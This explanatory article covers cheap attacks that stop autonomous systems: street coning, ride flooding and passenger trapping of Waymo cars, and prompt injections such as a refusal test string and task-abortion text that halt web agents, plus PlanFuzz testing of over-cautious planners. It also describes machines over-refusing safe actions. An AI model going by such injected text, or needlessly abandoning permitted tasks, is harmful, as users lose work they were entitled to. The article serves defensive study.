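# Cheap tampering that stops driverless cars and web agents, and how to defend against it

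## Why a cautious machine can be stopped cheaply

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a user's task. Makers design both web agents and driverless cars to stop, refuse or ask for help when continuing looks unsafe. This caution prevents harm, but it also lets strangers put the machine out of service easily, because anyone who can make a situation look unsafe can make the machine stop.

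In San Francisco in 2023, two members of an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel ran up to an empty driverless car and set a traffic cone on its hood. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was (KQED, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*). The group calls this coning, and a coned car normally doesn't move until someone removes the cone.

In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor stopped an AI agent in a similar way. The agent, TomWikiAssist, ran on Anthropic's language model Claude and was writing articles against the site's rules. The editor pasted a line of text onto its talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages, and the agent went silent, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The line was a test string from Anthropic's documentation. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that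 developers needed a reliable way to trigger a refusal so that they could test how their software handled one. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

Both machines were in working order and behaved as designed. Anthropic's documentation confirms this for the agent. For the car it is a good inference, but not confirmed, because neither Waymo nor Cruise, the two companies then running most of the city's driverless cars, answered questions about why a cone disables their vehicles. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told reporters that developers can make such a vehicle as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and that it may then fail to drive normally even where driving is safe.

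The two cases differ somewhat, though. A cone on the hood plausibly leaves the car uncertain, while the test string left no uncertainty because it imitated a verdict that a safety filter had already reached. Text that works by persuading an agent to give up is closer to the cone, and disabling one string doesn't stop it.

### Availability, and what counts as an attack on it

Availability is the share of time, or of tasks, in which a system does its job. For web agents, researchers often measure it as utility under attack, the share of legitimate tasks an agent still completes when hostile content is present. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, and the attacker doesn't need to steal from the system or take control of it.

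A *semantic* denial-of-service attack changes what a working system perceives so that it decides to stop or give up, without crashing or overloading its software. The term comes from *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to driving. The attacker turns a normal decision into an overly conservative one, and the car fails to complete its trip or performs much worse. The result is a false stop, which is a stop, refusal or abandoned task when continuing would have been safe.

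Flooding is one of several better-known problems that look similar to a bystander. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, describes how Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at once, after which the company disabled rides until the next morning. The trouble came from the number of cars, not from any car's misjudgment. Agents can be flooded too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester repeatedly emailed an agent attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after ten emails the owner's mail server stopped working.

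Semantic denial of service leaves the machine's sensors working and gives them something real to detect, whereas jamming or blinding a sensor deprives the machine of information. Slashing a car's tyres or setting it on fire disables it through physical damage, however boldly it was programmed to drive. Causing a collision usually requires the opposite error, in which the car goes when it should have waited.

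Coning does not fit neatly into this scheme. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives two explanations, that the cars treat cones as marking no-go zones and that the cones obstruct the cameras. The first is semantic and the second is closer to blinding. Unless the companies answer, an outsider cannot say how much each contributes. A cone in the road directly ahead is a different case, because any driver should stop for it, though a human driver would then get out and move it.

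### From sensing to a stop in a driverless car

A driverless car turns sensor data into movement in four stages. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and sizes, while a parallel step locates the car on its map. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning determines whether the car goes, stops, turns or changes lane. Control converts that decision into steering, throttle and brake commands.

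In the systems that Wan and colleagues describe, the planner has three layers. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning makes choices such as whether to wait at a junction or pull out, and local planning draws the exact path. Semantic denial of service targets the behavioural layer, and it can happen even when perception is entirely correct. The planner keeps a safety buffer, a minimum distance between the car and any object, and treats a lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car. Too wide a buffer can make the planner treat a lane as blocked when a person would easily drive down it. To test for this, Wan and colleagues wrote planning invariants, rules stating that under given harmless conditions the planner must not give up the manoeuvre.

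Wan and colleagues suppose that production planners lean towards caution because one fatal crash, whoever is at fault, can bring lawsuits and get a business suspended or sold. A needless stop usually delays the trip by only minutes. Waymo's help page for riders describes its driving system as "designed to be cautious and defensive". Manufacturers choose how cautious to make their cars, and an attacker benefits from whatever level they choose.

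When a car cannot continue its trip at all, it should reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The causes it lists include mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, a human driver who does not take over on request, and leaving the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds for which the makers intend the system). How the car stops depends on the situation. In Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt on the spot. Drafting notes for United Nations rules on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, list stopping in lane as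 one possible end state.

So a car stopped in a live lane may be doing what the standards allow. It may also not have reached a minimal risk condition, because a car that pauses for an obstacle and is set to continue has not abandoned its trip. The industry found the terms for these stops confusing enough that in December 2025 SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offered a taxonomy.

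When a driverless car hesitates, remote staff may be able to help before it stops for good. They answer the car's queries from a distance, normally without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends a query about which lane they are meant to close. The human agent can look through the exterior cameras, rewind the footage, name a lane or propose a path. The driving system takes the answer into account but keeps control throughout, and it may still stop if it computes that stopping is safest. If the car cannot resume by itself, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

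Waymo deliberately keeps few remote assistants on duty. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), there were about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously. By contrast, the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide let staff drive cars remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Remote advice can help a car deal with an ambiguous scene, but it can't remove a cone from the hood.

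### The loop of a web agent

A web agent repeats one short loop instead of using a chain of specialised stages. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. The software collects the content of the current page, as page code, a screenshot or both, and sends it to the language model with the user's original task. The model returns a next step, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out that step, the page changes, and the loop begins again.

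A web agent is vulnerable because its model receives the user's task together with everything on the page, including readers' comments and advertisements. The model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. A prompt injection is text placed on a page so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can plant one by posting a comment on a page that the agent will read, without access to the agent or the user's computer.

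Stopping an agent has fewer preconditions than most ways of exploiting its user. Of the nine kinds of attack that Shapira and colleagues catalogue, two target availability. In task abortion, page text convinces the agent that its task is finished or that it must halt at once. In the infinite loop, page text makes the agent repeat an action endlessly; one agent in their tests reloaded a page for several minutes and then crashed. Only task abortion is strictly semantic denial of service, since the loop ends in resource exhaustion. Neither attack has any precondition, and both apply to every type of agent in the study. By contrast, switching on a user's camera requires that the user has already granted a site permission, and posting in the user's name requires a live login or stored credentials.

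Developers put guardrails, separate checks that allow or block an agent's next action, at several points around this loop. A scanner can look for injected instructions before the model reads the page. A second model can compare each proposed action with the user's task before the software executes it. The agent can also ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as a purchase or a public post. Other filters check the model's output. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documents classifiers that can end a response partway through, and the test string existed to exercise this mechanism. Each check also needs a rule for what happens when it doesn't answer in time. A fail-open check lets the action through, while a fail-closed check blocks it. Failing closed is safer against theft, but it lets an attacker block the agent's action by stalling the check.

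Most of these checks look for an agent doing too much. Shapira and colleagues list which attacks each defence addresses. Among their oversight measures and limits on what an agent may do, only the scanner for injected text covers task abortion, while user confirmation, restricted permissions and rate limits do not. Giving up is not a sensitive action, so it doesn't trigger a request for the user's permission.

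### Who does this, and what it costs them

Protesters want people to see the stop. A Safe Street Rebel organiser said the group liked the image of a machine with billions of dollars behind it "being disabled by a common traffic cone". The protesters needed a cone and e-bikes to get away on. Pranksters such as Walz have even less at stake in the outcome. His stunt mainly required 49 willing friends.

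In 2022, Wan and colleagues raised the hypothetical that one driverless-car company could sabotage another for financial gain. The nearest real case is in Denver, where a man has repeatedly boxed in Waymo's cars with cones and thrown eggs at them since the company began service there in September 2026. Police traced his Toyota Corolla to a fleet available for lease to drivers for Lyft, a competing ride service, according to extracts from their report in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The link to a rival is suggestive, but the man remains unidentified and nobody has established his motive. Waymo counts at least 30 episodes and about $2,000 spent cleaning off the eggs, or some $67 per episode. It has not published what the cones cost it in lost rides and staff time.

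Sometimes the target is the passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported on vandalism that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger". If a car will not drive at people standing close to it, they can trap its passenger for as long as they stay, without any equipment. Counting lost minutes is the wrong way to measure the harm when the passenger is the target.

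On the web, the person most likely to stop an agent may have a fair claim to do so. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added Anthropic's test string to every page of the blog. A politer option is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, points out that compliance is voluntary. Wikipedia's editors were likewise enforcing their site's own rule. The user's task still fails, but a defence that treats every stop text as an attack will also override people who simply don't want agents on their pages. These people need to paste the text only once for it to work on every susceptible agent that visits the page.

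### The same stops without an attacker

Cautious machines also stop when nobody is trying to stop them. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking its road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner but could not confirm it. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymos that sat at an intersection for 50 minutes, with no report of interference. An attacker can also choose when, where and how often the stops happen. Wan and colleagues give the example of a blocked road in front of a fire station.

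A single stop is therefore weak evidence of intent, and there are even fewer clues in software than on a street. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) is the stopped agent's own account of the Wikipedia episode, so its details deserve some caution, but the failure it describes is familiar. Each time the agent's scheduled job fetched the talk page, the session ended without an error message, as it would have after a timeout or a bug. The logs did show policy violations, but these misdirected the search toward the agent's own conduct. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The editor had announced the test in plain words beside the string, but that didn't help until someone thought to look at the page.

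Proof of tampering on the street tends to come from repetition, as in Denver, where a company investigator linked seven episodes to one man. California's new rules for driverless vehicles expand the reporting of immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, but the counts alone won't show which vehicles were sabotaged.

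## What has happened on the streets

Until those reports accumulate, the public record of deliberate obstruction consists of news stories, a few police files and a lot of phone video. It starts in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo began testing vans in 2017.

### Arizona, when the vans still carried drivers

People in the city of Chandler attacked driverless vehicles nearly two dozen times in two years, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a repost of a press report from the time. One man slashed the tyre of a van idling at an intersection, which would have disabled any car. A Jeep driver came closer to semantic denial of service by making a point of bullying Waymo's vans off the road, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021). This works only on a vehicle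 that gives way, and the bully loses nothing as long as the van keeps doing so.

By 2020 people were also throwing eggs. One man followed the vans all day in his car to hit several of them. Police reports released by Chandler and neighbouring Tempe, and quoted by Gizmodo Australia, describe a man in a black car throwing eggs and someone else throwing an ice-cream cone through a van's open window. They also record implied threats against the backup drivers Waymo had in its vehicles at the time. Because a backup driver could take the wheel and leave, an egging in Arizona was a nuisance but seldom stopped a van for long. Having a driver on board did not always help, though. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* describes a pedestrian in Arizona who jumped on the hood of a Waymo and punctured the windshield, injuring the employee at the wheel.

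It is much harder to know how often ordinary drivers took advantage of timid cars. Drivers don't report themselves to the police for cutting in front of a driverless car, and the Jeep driver made the news because the behavior was extreme. The cars have also changed. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes the Waymo as "surprisingly decisive". The car crept forward at a stop sign to get a better view, and when another car left it stranded in an intersection as the light turned red, it checked behind itself and backed up. This was one reporter's first ride, but it suggests that a pushy driver gains less today than in 2018. Assertive driving helps little against a cone on the hood or a person holding the bumper, and most of the later cases involve objects or people at very close range.

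### The cones of San Francisco, summer 2023

Safe Street Rebel timed its campaign to a vote by the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission was due to decide on 13 July 2023 whether Waymo and Cruise could run their taxi services in San Francisco around the clock. On 5 July the group announced a "Week of Cone" with a video that accused the companies of blocking buses and emergency vehicles and invited viewers to join in (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The video later disappeared from TikTok but kept circulating elsewhere. The commission did not vote until 10 August, which gave the campaign another four weeks.

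For *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, Kerr followed members of the group for an evening and reported that they did not cone cars on bus routes or touch a car with a passenger in it. She watched them run at a car, see people inside, wish them a good night and back off. Their rules allowed coning on other busy streets, and the Waymo they coned that night was stuck in the middle of the street. A Cruise spokesperson said that obstructing the cars "risks creating traffic congestion". The members wore masks because they did not know whether what they were doing was legal. Their rules protected passengers and bus riders from the group's own members, but strangers who had seen the video did not have to follow them.

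KQED reported dozens of conings over a few months. At the time, Waymo had about 100 cars out at a time, and Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 at night. If "dozens" means sixty over two months, there was one coning a night among roughly 400 cars, so Cruise was probably right to tell Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet. This estimate is crude because Cruise gave the press no count and Waymo gave Taylor no comment. It is also unknown how long the stops lasted. A coned car stood until someone came to free it, which could take two minutes if a passer-by helped or much longer if a company crew had to come.

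The cars were also causing trouble without any provocation. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. Some cars blocked firehouse driveways or refused to move for first responders, and others drove through emergency tape or over fire hoses. Kerr also reports that nearly a dozen cars froze in the street after a concert that August. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser said. On these numbers, the conings and the unprovoked failures were similar in scale, but the unprovoked failures were worse because they held up fire engines.

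The campaign failed to sway the commission, which sided with the companies by three votes to one. Later in August, the Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, not because of the cones. Members of the group were still going out at night to cone cars after the vote.

#### What the cone does

It is well established that a cone stops the car, but not whether it does so by blocking the sensors or by registering as an obstacle. None of the explanations in the press comes from someone who has seen the companies' software. Kerr writes that the cone confuses the car's sensors, but also that it is unclear why it works. Wan's research used open-source data, not the two companies' systems. A strict rule against driving through cones cannot fully explain the stops, because a passenger told Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside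 self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, that his Waymo had driven through a line of them.

The fix depends on the answer. If the cone blocks a camera, engineers need to change where the sensors sit or how well they cover for each other, but if the planner is too strict, they need to change its rule. It is less clear that the car should behave differently in the meantime. A car that drove off with a loose cone on its hood might drop it in front of another vehicle, and part of the car's view might be blocked. Stopping may therefore be the correct response rather than a false stop, since the car cannot remove the cone itself.

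### Fifty orders for one dead-end street

Riley Walz, a software engineer, staged a stunt in July 2025 and published it that October. At dusk, 50 people gathered on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at once, but nobody got in. By his account, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. The company later switched off all rides within two blocks until the morning. In the meantime, three or four human drivers drove around the jam.

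If all 50 paid, the group's bill was $250. Waymo lost the use of the cars that came while they drove out and waited, along with a night's business in a small area. The figure of 50 cars appears in headlines, but Walz wrote in his post that 50 people placed orders, and he doesn't say how many cars reached the street. SFist (2025) couldn't establish which street it was. Google, whose parent company Alphabet owns Waymo, offered no comment, and Waymo did not answer Hong when he asked about it in August 2026. The details therefore depend on Walz's account and his friends' footage.

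Walz called it the world's first "WAYMO DDOS", after distributed denial of service, in which many computers flood one server with requests. The name fits, since the attack was a flood of valid orders. The weakness was in the booking system, which accepted dozens of simultaneous pickups on a street with one way out. A less cautious planner or a narrower safety buffer would have made no difference, and 50 human taxi drivers sent to the same spot would also have jammed the street. A defence therefore belongs in the booking system, for instance a limit on pickups per block or a higher fee for not turning up.

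Most of the outage came from Waymo's response. The cars were gone in about ten minutes, but Waymo kept the service off all night. That was a reasonable precaution with 50 pranksters standing in the road, and Walz himself said that Waymo "handled this well". Still, estimates of the disruption a flood of orders can cause should include the hours the operator chooses to stay closed as well as the minutes cars are stuck. Walz compared the jam to the end of a big concert. Two years earlier, a concert had left nearly a dozen driverless cars stuck, so if his account is right, the cars had become better at getting out of a crowd.

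### Denver, autumn 2026

The Denver case is the longest known series of attacks by one person. Waymo opened a limited service covering about 60 square miles there in September 2026, and someone began egging its cars the same month. The police report, quoted on Slashdot, describes a man who stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, takes orange cones from the boot and puts them around the vehicle "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He throws eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat, and drives off.

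While the Corolla is stopped in front of the driverless car, a human driver would be stuck too. Once it leaves, only the cones block the driverless car, which stays stuck because it has no driver to move them. The press accounts leave out how long the delay lasts after the Corolla leaves and whether any of the cars had passengers.

The figure of 30 episodes comes from Waymo, although Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, attributes it to the police. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work*, a Waymo investigator told the police that the company had recorded the incidents, and formally reported seven of them. Tangermann places all seven in October. The police file therefore covers only those seven, and Waymo's own count is the only source for the other two dozen or so. There is no particular reason to doubt that count, since the cars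 carry cameras on every side, but nobody outside Waymo has publicly checked it.

The cost figure is even vaguer. Slashdot reports that Waymo spent about $2,000 on cleaning, Tangermann says the incidents cost roughly $2,000 "in total", and Stumpf says the company paid "up to $2,000". None makes clear which incidents the sum covers. The estimate of $67 an episode is right only if the sum covers all 30 episodes. Tangermann gives the sum directly after the seven October eggings, and if it covers only those, each one cost about $286. Neither figure includes the time the egged cars spent out of service.

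Denver's prosecutors declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," said Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney. His office regards the episode as a civil matter. Waymo says there was damage, citing the cleaning bills and the cars it had to withdraw. Accounts differ on how hard the company pushed for charges. *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*, a French account, says that Waymo asked for a prosecution, but the company's spokesman told the *Denver Post* only that Waymo supports officers who see conduct they think warrants enforcement.

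Jablow's reasoning would excuse almost every attack of this kind, because these attacks stop a working car without damaging it. Once someone has washed off the eggs and collected the cones, the taxi shows no sign of the attack. A test based on damage to the vehicle does not count the loss of its use. Whether Colorado's statutes require damage is a legal question for later. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the city attorney on another way to make the man stop. As of early December 2026 he had not been named, although the police have photographs and video of him and know his car.

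### With a passenger inside

Safe Street Rebel left occupied cars alone. Other people have not, and these are the most serious cases on record.

On 9 May 2026 attackers surrounded a Waymo carrying a passenger in San Francisco. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, one man grabbed the bumper and the car stayed where it was. Others smashed its windows and climbed on it. The passenger asked Waymo's remote support to move the car, and support declined. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy, and said he had feared the attackers would kill him. The entry relies on a single report, which is mostly the passenger's own account.

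The car need not have malfunctioned in that incident. A car that pulls away from a man holding its bumper may drag him or run him over, and a remote worker looking through the cameras cannot be sure that it won't. Waymo's remote staff also only advise the driving system, so the car might not have moved even if they had approved it. As a result, one person with no tools could hold the car in place while others broke into it. A human taxi driver might have reversed, honked or inched forward until the man let go. Some would have accelerated, and a jury might well have excused them.

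In an earlier case, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man in August 2025 over several incidents in the South of Market district, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025). Hoodline (2025) counts four incidents and says that he allegedly escalated from putting cones on the cars' sensors to stamping through windshields while passengers were inside. The announcement of charges does not prove these accusations, but they suggest why San Francisco could charge someone when Denver did not, since a broken windshield is plainly damage.

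Crowds have also stopped driverless cars, though with less purpose. Just before 2 a.m. one night around the start of September 2025, police in San Francisco's Marina District answered a call about a blocked Waymo. Video in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) shows men climbing on the cars and jumping off to cheers, with three Waymos stalled at one point. That October, a group in Austin, Texas, blocked a Waymo until officers made them move. A bystander told Motor1 that one of the men had grabbed her phone and hurt her finger, so these incidents can also harm people outside the car.

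These reports document harassment and vandalism, but none so far describes a robbery. Robbery of a trapped passenger is still plausible, because a robber could use the same method and the passenger has no driver to turn to.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What people did | Vehicles or incidents | How long | Known cost | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, Arizona, from 2017 | Slashed tyres, attacked vans | Nearly two dozen attacks in two years | – | – | – | Safe Home Alabama |
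| San Francisco, summer 2023 | Put cones on the hoods of empty cars | Dozens | Until someone removed the cone | – | Regulator approved the expansion anyway; conings went on | KQED, Kerr |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | Ordered cars to one dead-end street | 50 orders | About 10 minutes; local rides off until morning | $5 no-show fees | Cars left by themselves | Bedigan |
| San Francisco, charged August 2025 | Allegedly coned cars, then broke windshields | Four incidents | – | – | Criminal charges | Hoodline |
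| San Francisco, about September 2025 | Climbed on cars | Three stalled at once | – | – | Police attended | Wang |
| Austin, October 2025 | Stood in a car's way | One | Until police came | – | Police moved the group | Motor1 |
| San Francisco, May 2026 | Held the bumper, smashed windows | One, with a passenger | – | Possible cut; therapy for the passenger | – | AI Incident Database |
| Denver, September to November 2026 | Boxed cars in with a car and cones, threw eggs | At least 30 by Waymo's count, seven reported to police | – | About $2,000 in cleaning, plus lost service | No charges; evidence still being collected | Slashdot, Tangermann |

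The duration column is mostly empty, though an operator would need those figures to calculate lost availability. Thirty cars blocked for three minutes each would lose an hour and a half in total, but at an hour each they would lose 30 hours.

These cases also don't establish a rate. A rate for Denver would require the number of miles or trips driven there, which the coverage doesn't give. Thirty episodes in three months look few beside the four million or so driverless miles that Stumpf reports Waymo's cars cover each week, but that figure isn't specific to Denver. Protests and pranks are also over-represented because the people behind them wanted an audience and brought cameras. Someone who stands in front of a car for a minute to amuse a friend leaves no trace outside the company's logs, so such incidents could be common or rare.

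The number of articles is also a poor guide to how common obstruction is. The Denver stories draw on the same police report and the same company, and copying introduces mistakes. Scottish Legal News, for example, says Waymo's service in the city began in September 2025, which is a year too early. Operators have much better evidence because their cars film their surroundings and record when they stop. A count of deliberate obstructions per thousand trips, with the minutes lost to each, would be more useful than the video published so far.

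## Testing a driving planner for excessive caution

Operators' logs cover only stops that have already happened, but a developer can look for false stops before release by running the planner through simulated scenes and searching for harmless ones in which the car fails to proceed. Wan and colleagues were the first to do this systematically. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs to make it fail. It found nine flaws in the planners of two open-source driving systems, seven of which could leave a car permanently stopped.

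### Recognising an unnecessary stop

A simulator can detect a collision by checking whether two shapes overlap. It has no comparable check for an unnecessary stop, because whether a stop is necessary depends on the scene. A car is right to stop for a box in its lane but not for one on the pavement. A time limit can reveal that the car failed to arrive, but not whether it had a good reason to wait.

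Testers call a rule that separates correct results from faulty ones an oracle. Earlier tests of driving software mostly took their oracles from safety requirements, above all the requirement not to hit anything, and a car that never moves satisfies most of those. Wan and colleagues needed an oracle for the opposite error. Their rule is that if it is safe to drive, the planner must not stop. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can write down what "safe to drive" means for every street.

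Their planning invariants avoid this by covering only clear cases. Each one applies to a single driving situation. When a car is following a lane, for example, the surrounding objects must meet roughly these conditions:

- every fixed object lies completely outside the lane;
- every other vehicle is either following behind or on a path that doesn't concern the car;
- every pedestrian is off the road and shows no sign of stepping onto it.

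If all of these conditions hold, the planner must keep driving. The researchers wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, parking, and junctions with stop signs or traffic lights. They took the conditions from ordinary driving norms, such as a driver's handbook rule against blocking the normal movement of traffic.

As a result, a stop that breaks an invariant is very probably a false stop, but the invariants don't cover situations where careful drivers might disagree, such as a double-parked van or a cyclist wobbling along the edge of the lane. PlanFuzz therefore finds only the most blatant cases of over-caution.

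### Searching for a violation

The researchers recorded 40 normal simulated drives, five for each situation, and PlanFuzz uses the planner's individual decisions in them as starting points. It adds random objects to each one, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles. It then corrects any object that breaks the invariant's conditions, for example by moving a box out of the lane. The planner receives the exact size and position of everything in the scene, so faulty perception can't explain a wrong stop.

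Random trials alone are slow because the planner's output is nearly binary. If the car drives on in a thousand scenes, the results don't show which scene came closest to stopping it. PlanFuzz gets that information from the source code. A developer first marks the lines where the planner decides to stop. This took a researcher who knew the code less than an hour and fewer than 50 lines. PlanFuzz then traces the comparisons that lead to those lines and records, in every run, how near each comparison came to going the other way.

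Suppose the planner stops when the free width ahead falls below 2.11 metres. The car will drive on with either 2.2 or 3 metres free, but the 2.2-metre scene is much closer to causing a stop. PlanFuzz keeps the scenes that are closer to a stop, then alters and recombines them. It continues until the planner breaks the invariant or 100 rounds pass without progress.

### Nine flaws in two systems

Wan and colleagues tested three planners. Two came from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, the driving system published by the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner had changed considerably between those versions. The third came from Autoware, which the US Department of Transportation has used in its own vehicles. Seven of the flaws were in Apollo and two were in Autoware.

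| Situation | System | Worst result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Permanent stop | Buffer around fixed objects too wide |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Permanent stop | Buffer around fixed objects too wide |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Emergency stop | Buffer around vehicles in other lanes too wide |
| Changing lane | Apollo | Car never reaches its destination | Planner misjudges what another vehicle intends |
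| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Permanent stop | Planner misjudges what another vehicle intends |
| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Permanent stop | Probable coding error in a range check |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Permanent stop | Planner misjudges a standing pedestrian |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Planner misjudges a pedestrian who is leaving |
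| Stop sign | Apollo | Permanent stop | Planner counts parked bicycles as waiting traffic |

Only the range check looks like an ordinary bug that a patch could fix. The other eight flaws come from cautious settings or logic that the programmers presumably intended, so a code review could easily miss them.

At a stop sign, Apollo follows the usual rule that whoever arrives first goes first, so it keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that got there earlier and waits for them to leave. But the distance it uses to decide whether something is standing in a lane is larger than the width of a highway lane, so a bicycle parked beside the road can end up on the list. Because nobody is riding the bicycle, it never leaves, and in simulation this made the car wait at an empty junction.

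### How an empty lane comes to count as blocked

Apollo 5.0 determines whether a lane is passable by measuring the free width between a left and a right boundary. The boundaries start at the edges of the lane. For each nearby fixed object, the planner adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer on the side facing the car and moves the boundary inward if the buffer reaches into the lane.

A narrow urban lane is 2.7 metres wide. In the worst case buffers reach in from both sides, and the sum is:

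2.7 m − (2 × 0.4 m) = 1.9 m

Apollo's default car needs 2.11 metres of width, so the planner calculates that the empty lane is 21 centimetres too narrow. A real car of that width would fit with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the planner has no other lane to choose, so the car stays where it is.

The buffer and the width of the car are each reasonable on their own, but the buffer is fixed. It would have to be less than 0.3 metres to let this car through this lane, and a developer who lowered it would lower it on every other road as well. Wan and colleagues warn that the existing value may already be tuned for safety. They suggest, but did not build, a margin that changes with the circumstances, such as one that shrinks as the car slows down. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) describes a planner that varies its caution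 from case to case. The paper compares it with planners whose caution is fixed, from one that avoids every position another vehicle could possibly reach to one that adds no margin.

Autoware has the same kind of flaw, though its code is written quite differently. Its buffer is 1.2 metres wide, three times as wide as Apollo's. Two separate projects made the same mistake, which suggests it is easy to make.

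### How strong the evidence is

Wan and colleagues compared PlanFuzz with an ordinary fuzzer, which alters the planner's input data without using any information about roads. The ordinary fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in ten 24-hour runs from each starting point. PlanFuzz found them in 46 seconds on average, and the hardest took less than three minutes. The comparison slightly favors PlanFuzz because the researchers used only starting points from which it had already succeeded, but the difference is still clear.

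They also tested PlanFuzz with one part removed at a time. Without the guidance from the source code, random sampling within the invariants' conditions still found all nine flaws, in about three and a half minutes on average and 21 minutes at worst. With the guidance but without the step that corrects the objects' positions, PlanFuzz also found all nine, in under three minutes on average. The fuzzer that lacked both parts found none. A team that has written good invariants could therefore start with random sampling within their conditions and add the guidance later.

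The evidence that these flaws would occur on real roads is weaker. The researchers tested three of them more than ten times each in a simulator with the complete driving system, including perception. In the Autoware case, they left the car standing for about half an hour, then confirmed from the code that it would never move. To test with real sensor data, they marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a parking lot, set out a cardboard box and a trash can, and had a person drive a lidar-equipped Lincoln through it. They then fed the recording to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

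So the planner made the wrong decision on real data, but no self-driving car stopped in that test. The announcement by UC Irvine (2022), the lead researchers' university, does not make this clear. It describes a course set up to test "the reactions of driverless cars" and reports that boxes and bicycles made vehicles stop permanently on empty streets. The permanent stops happened in the simulator, and a human drove the real car for safety reasons.

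PlanFuzz has other limits, most of which its makers acknowledge:

- It needs the planner's source code, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial fleet. Nobody has published such a test of Waymo's planner or anyone else's.
- It can't prove that a planner has no flaws. The search may get stuck, or a flaw may appear only on a kind of road missing from the recordings.
- It gives examples of scenes that trigger a flaw, without showing how wide a range of scenes would do the same.
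- The versions are old. The researchers confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, then the latest release.

They also checked every violation by hand and report no false positives. That result depends on accepting the invariants. A developer who thinks a car should wait when it has 30 centimetres on each side would consider the narrow-lane stop correct and count that violation as a false positive.

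It is unclear how the developers reacted to these findings. Wan and colleagues describe no reply from Baidu or Autoware's maintainers in the body of their paper, and UC Irvine's announcement mentions none. In the announcement, Qi Alfred Chen, the professor who led the work, says that cars can't tell objects left by accident from objects left on purpose. A tester doesn't need to make that distinction, because the same invariant covers both cases.

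### Later tests of Apollo

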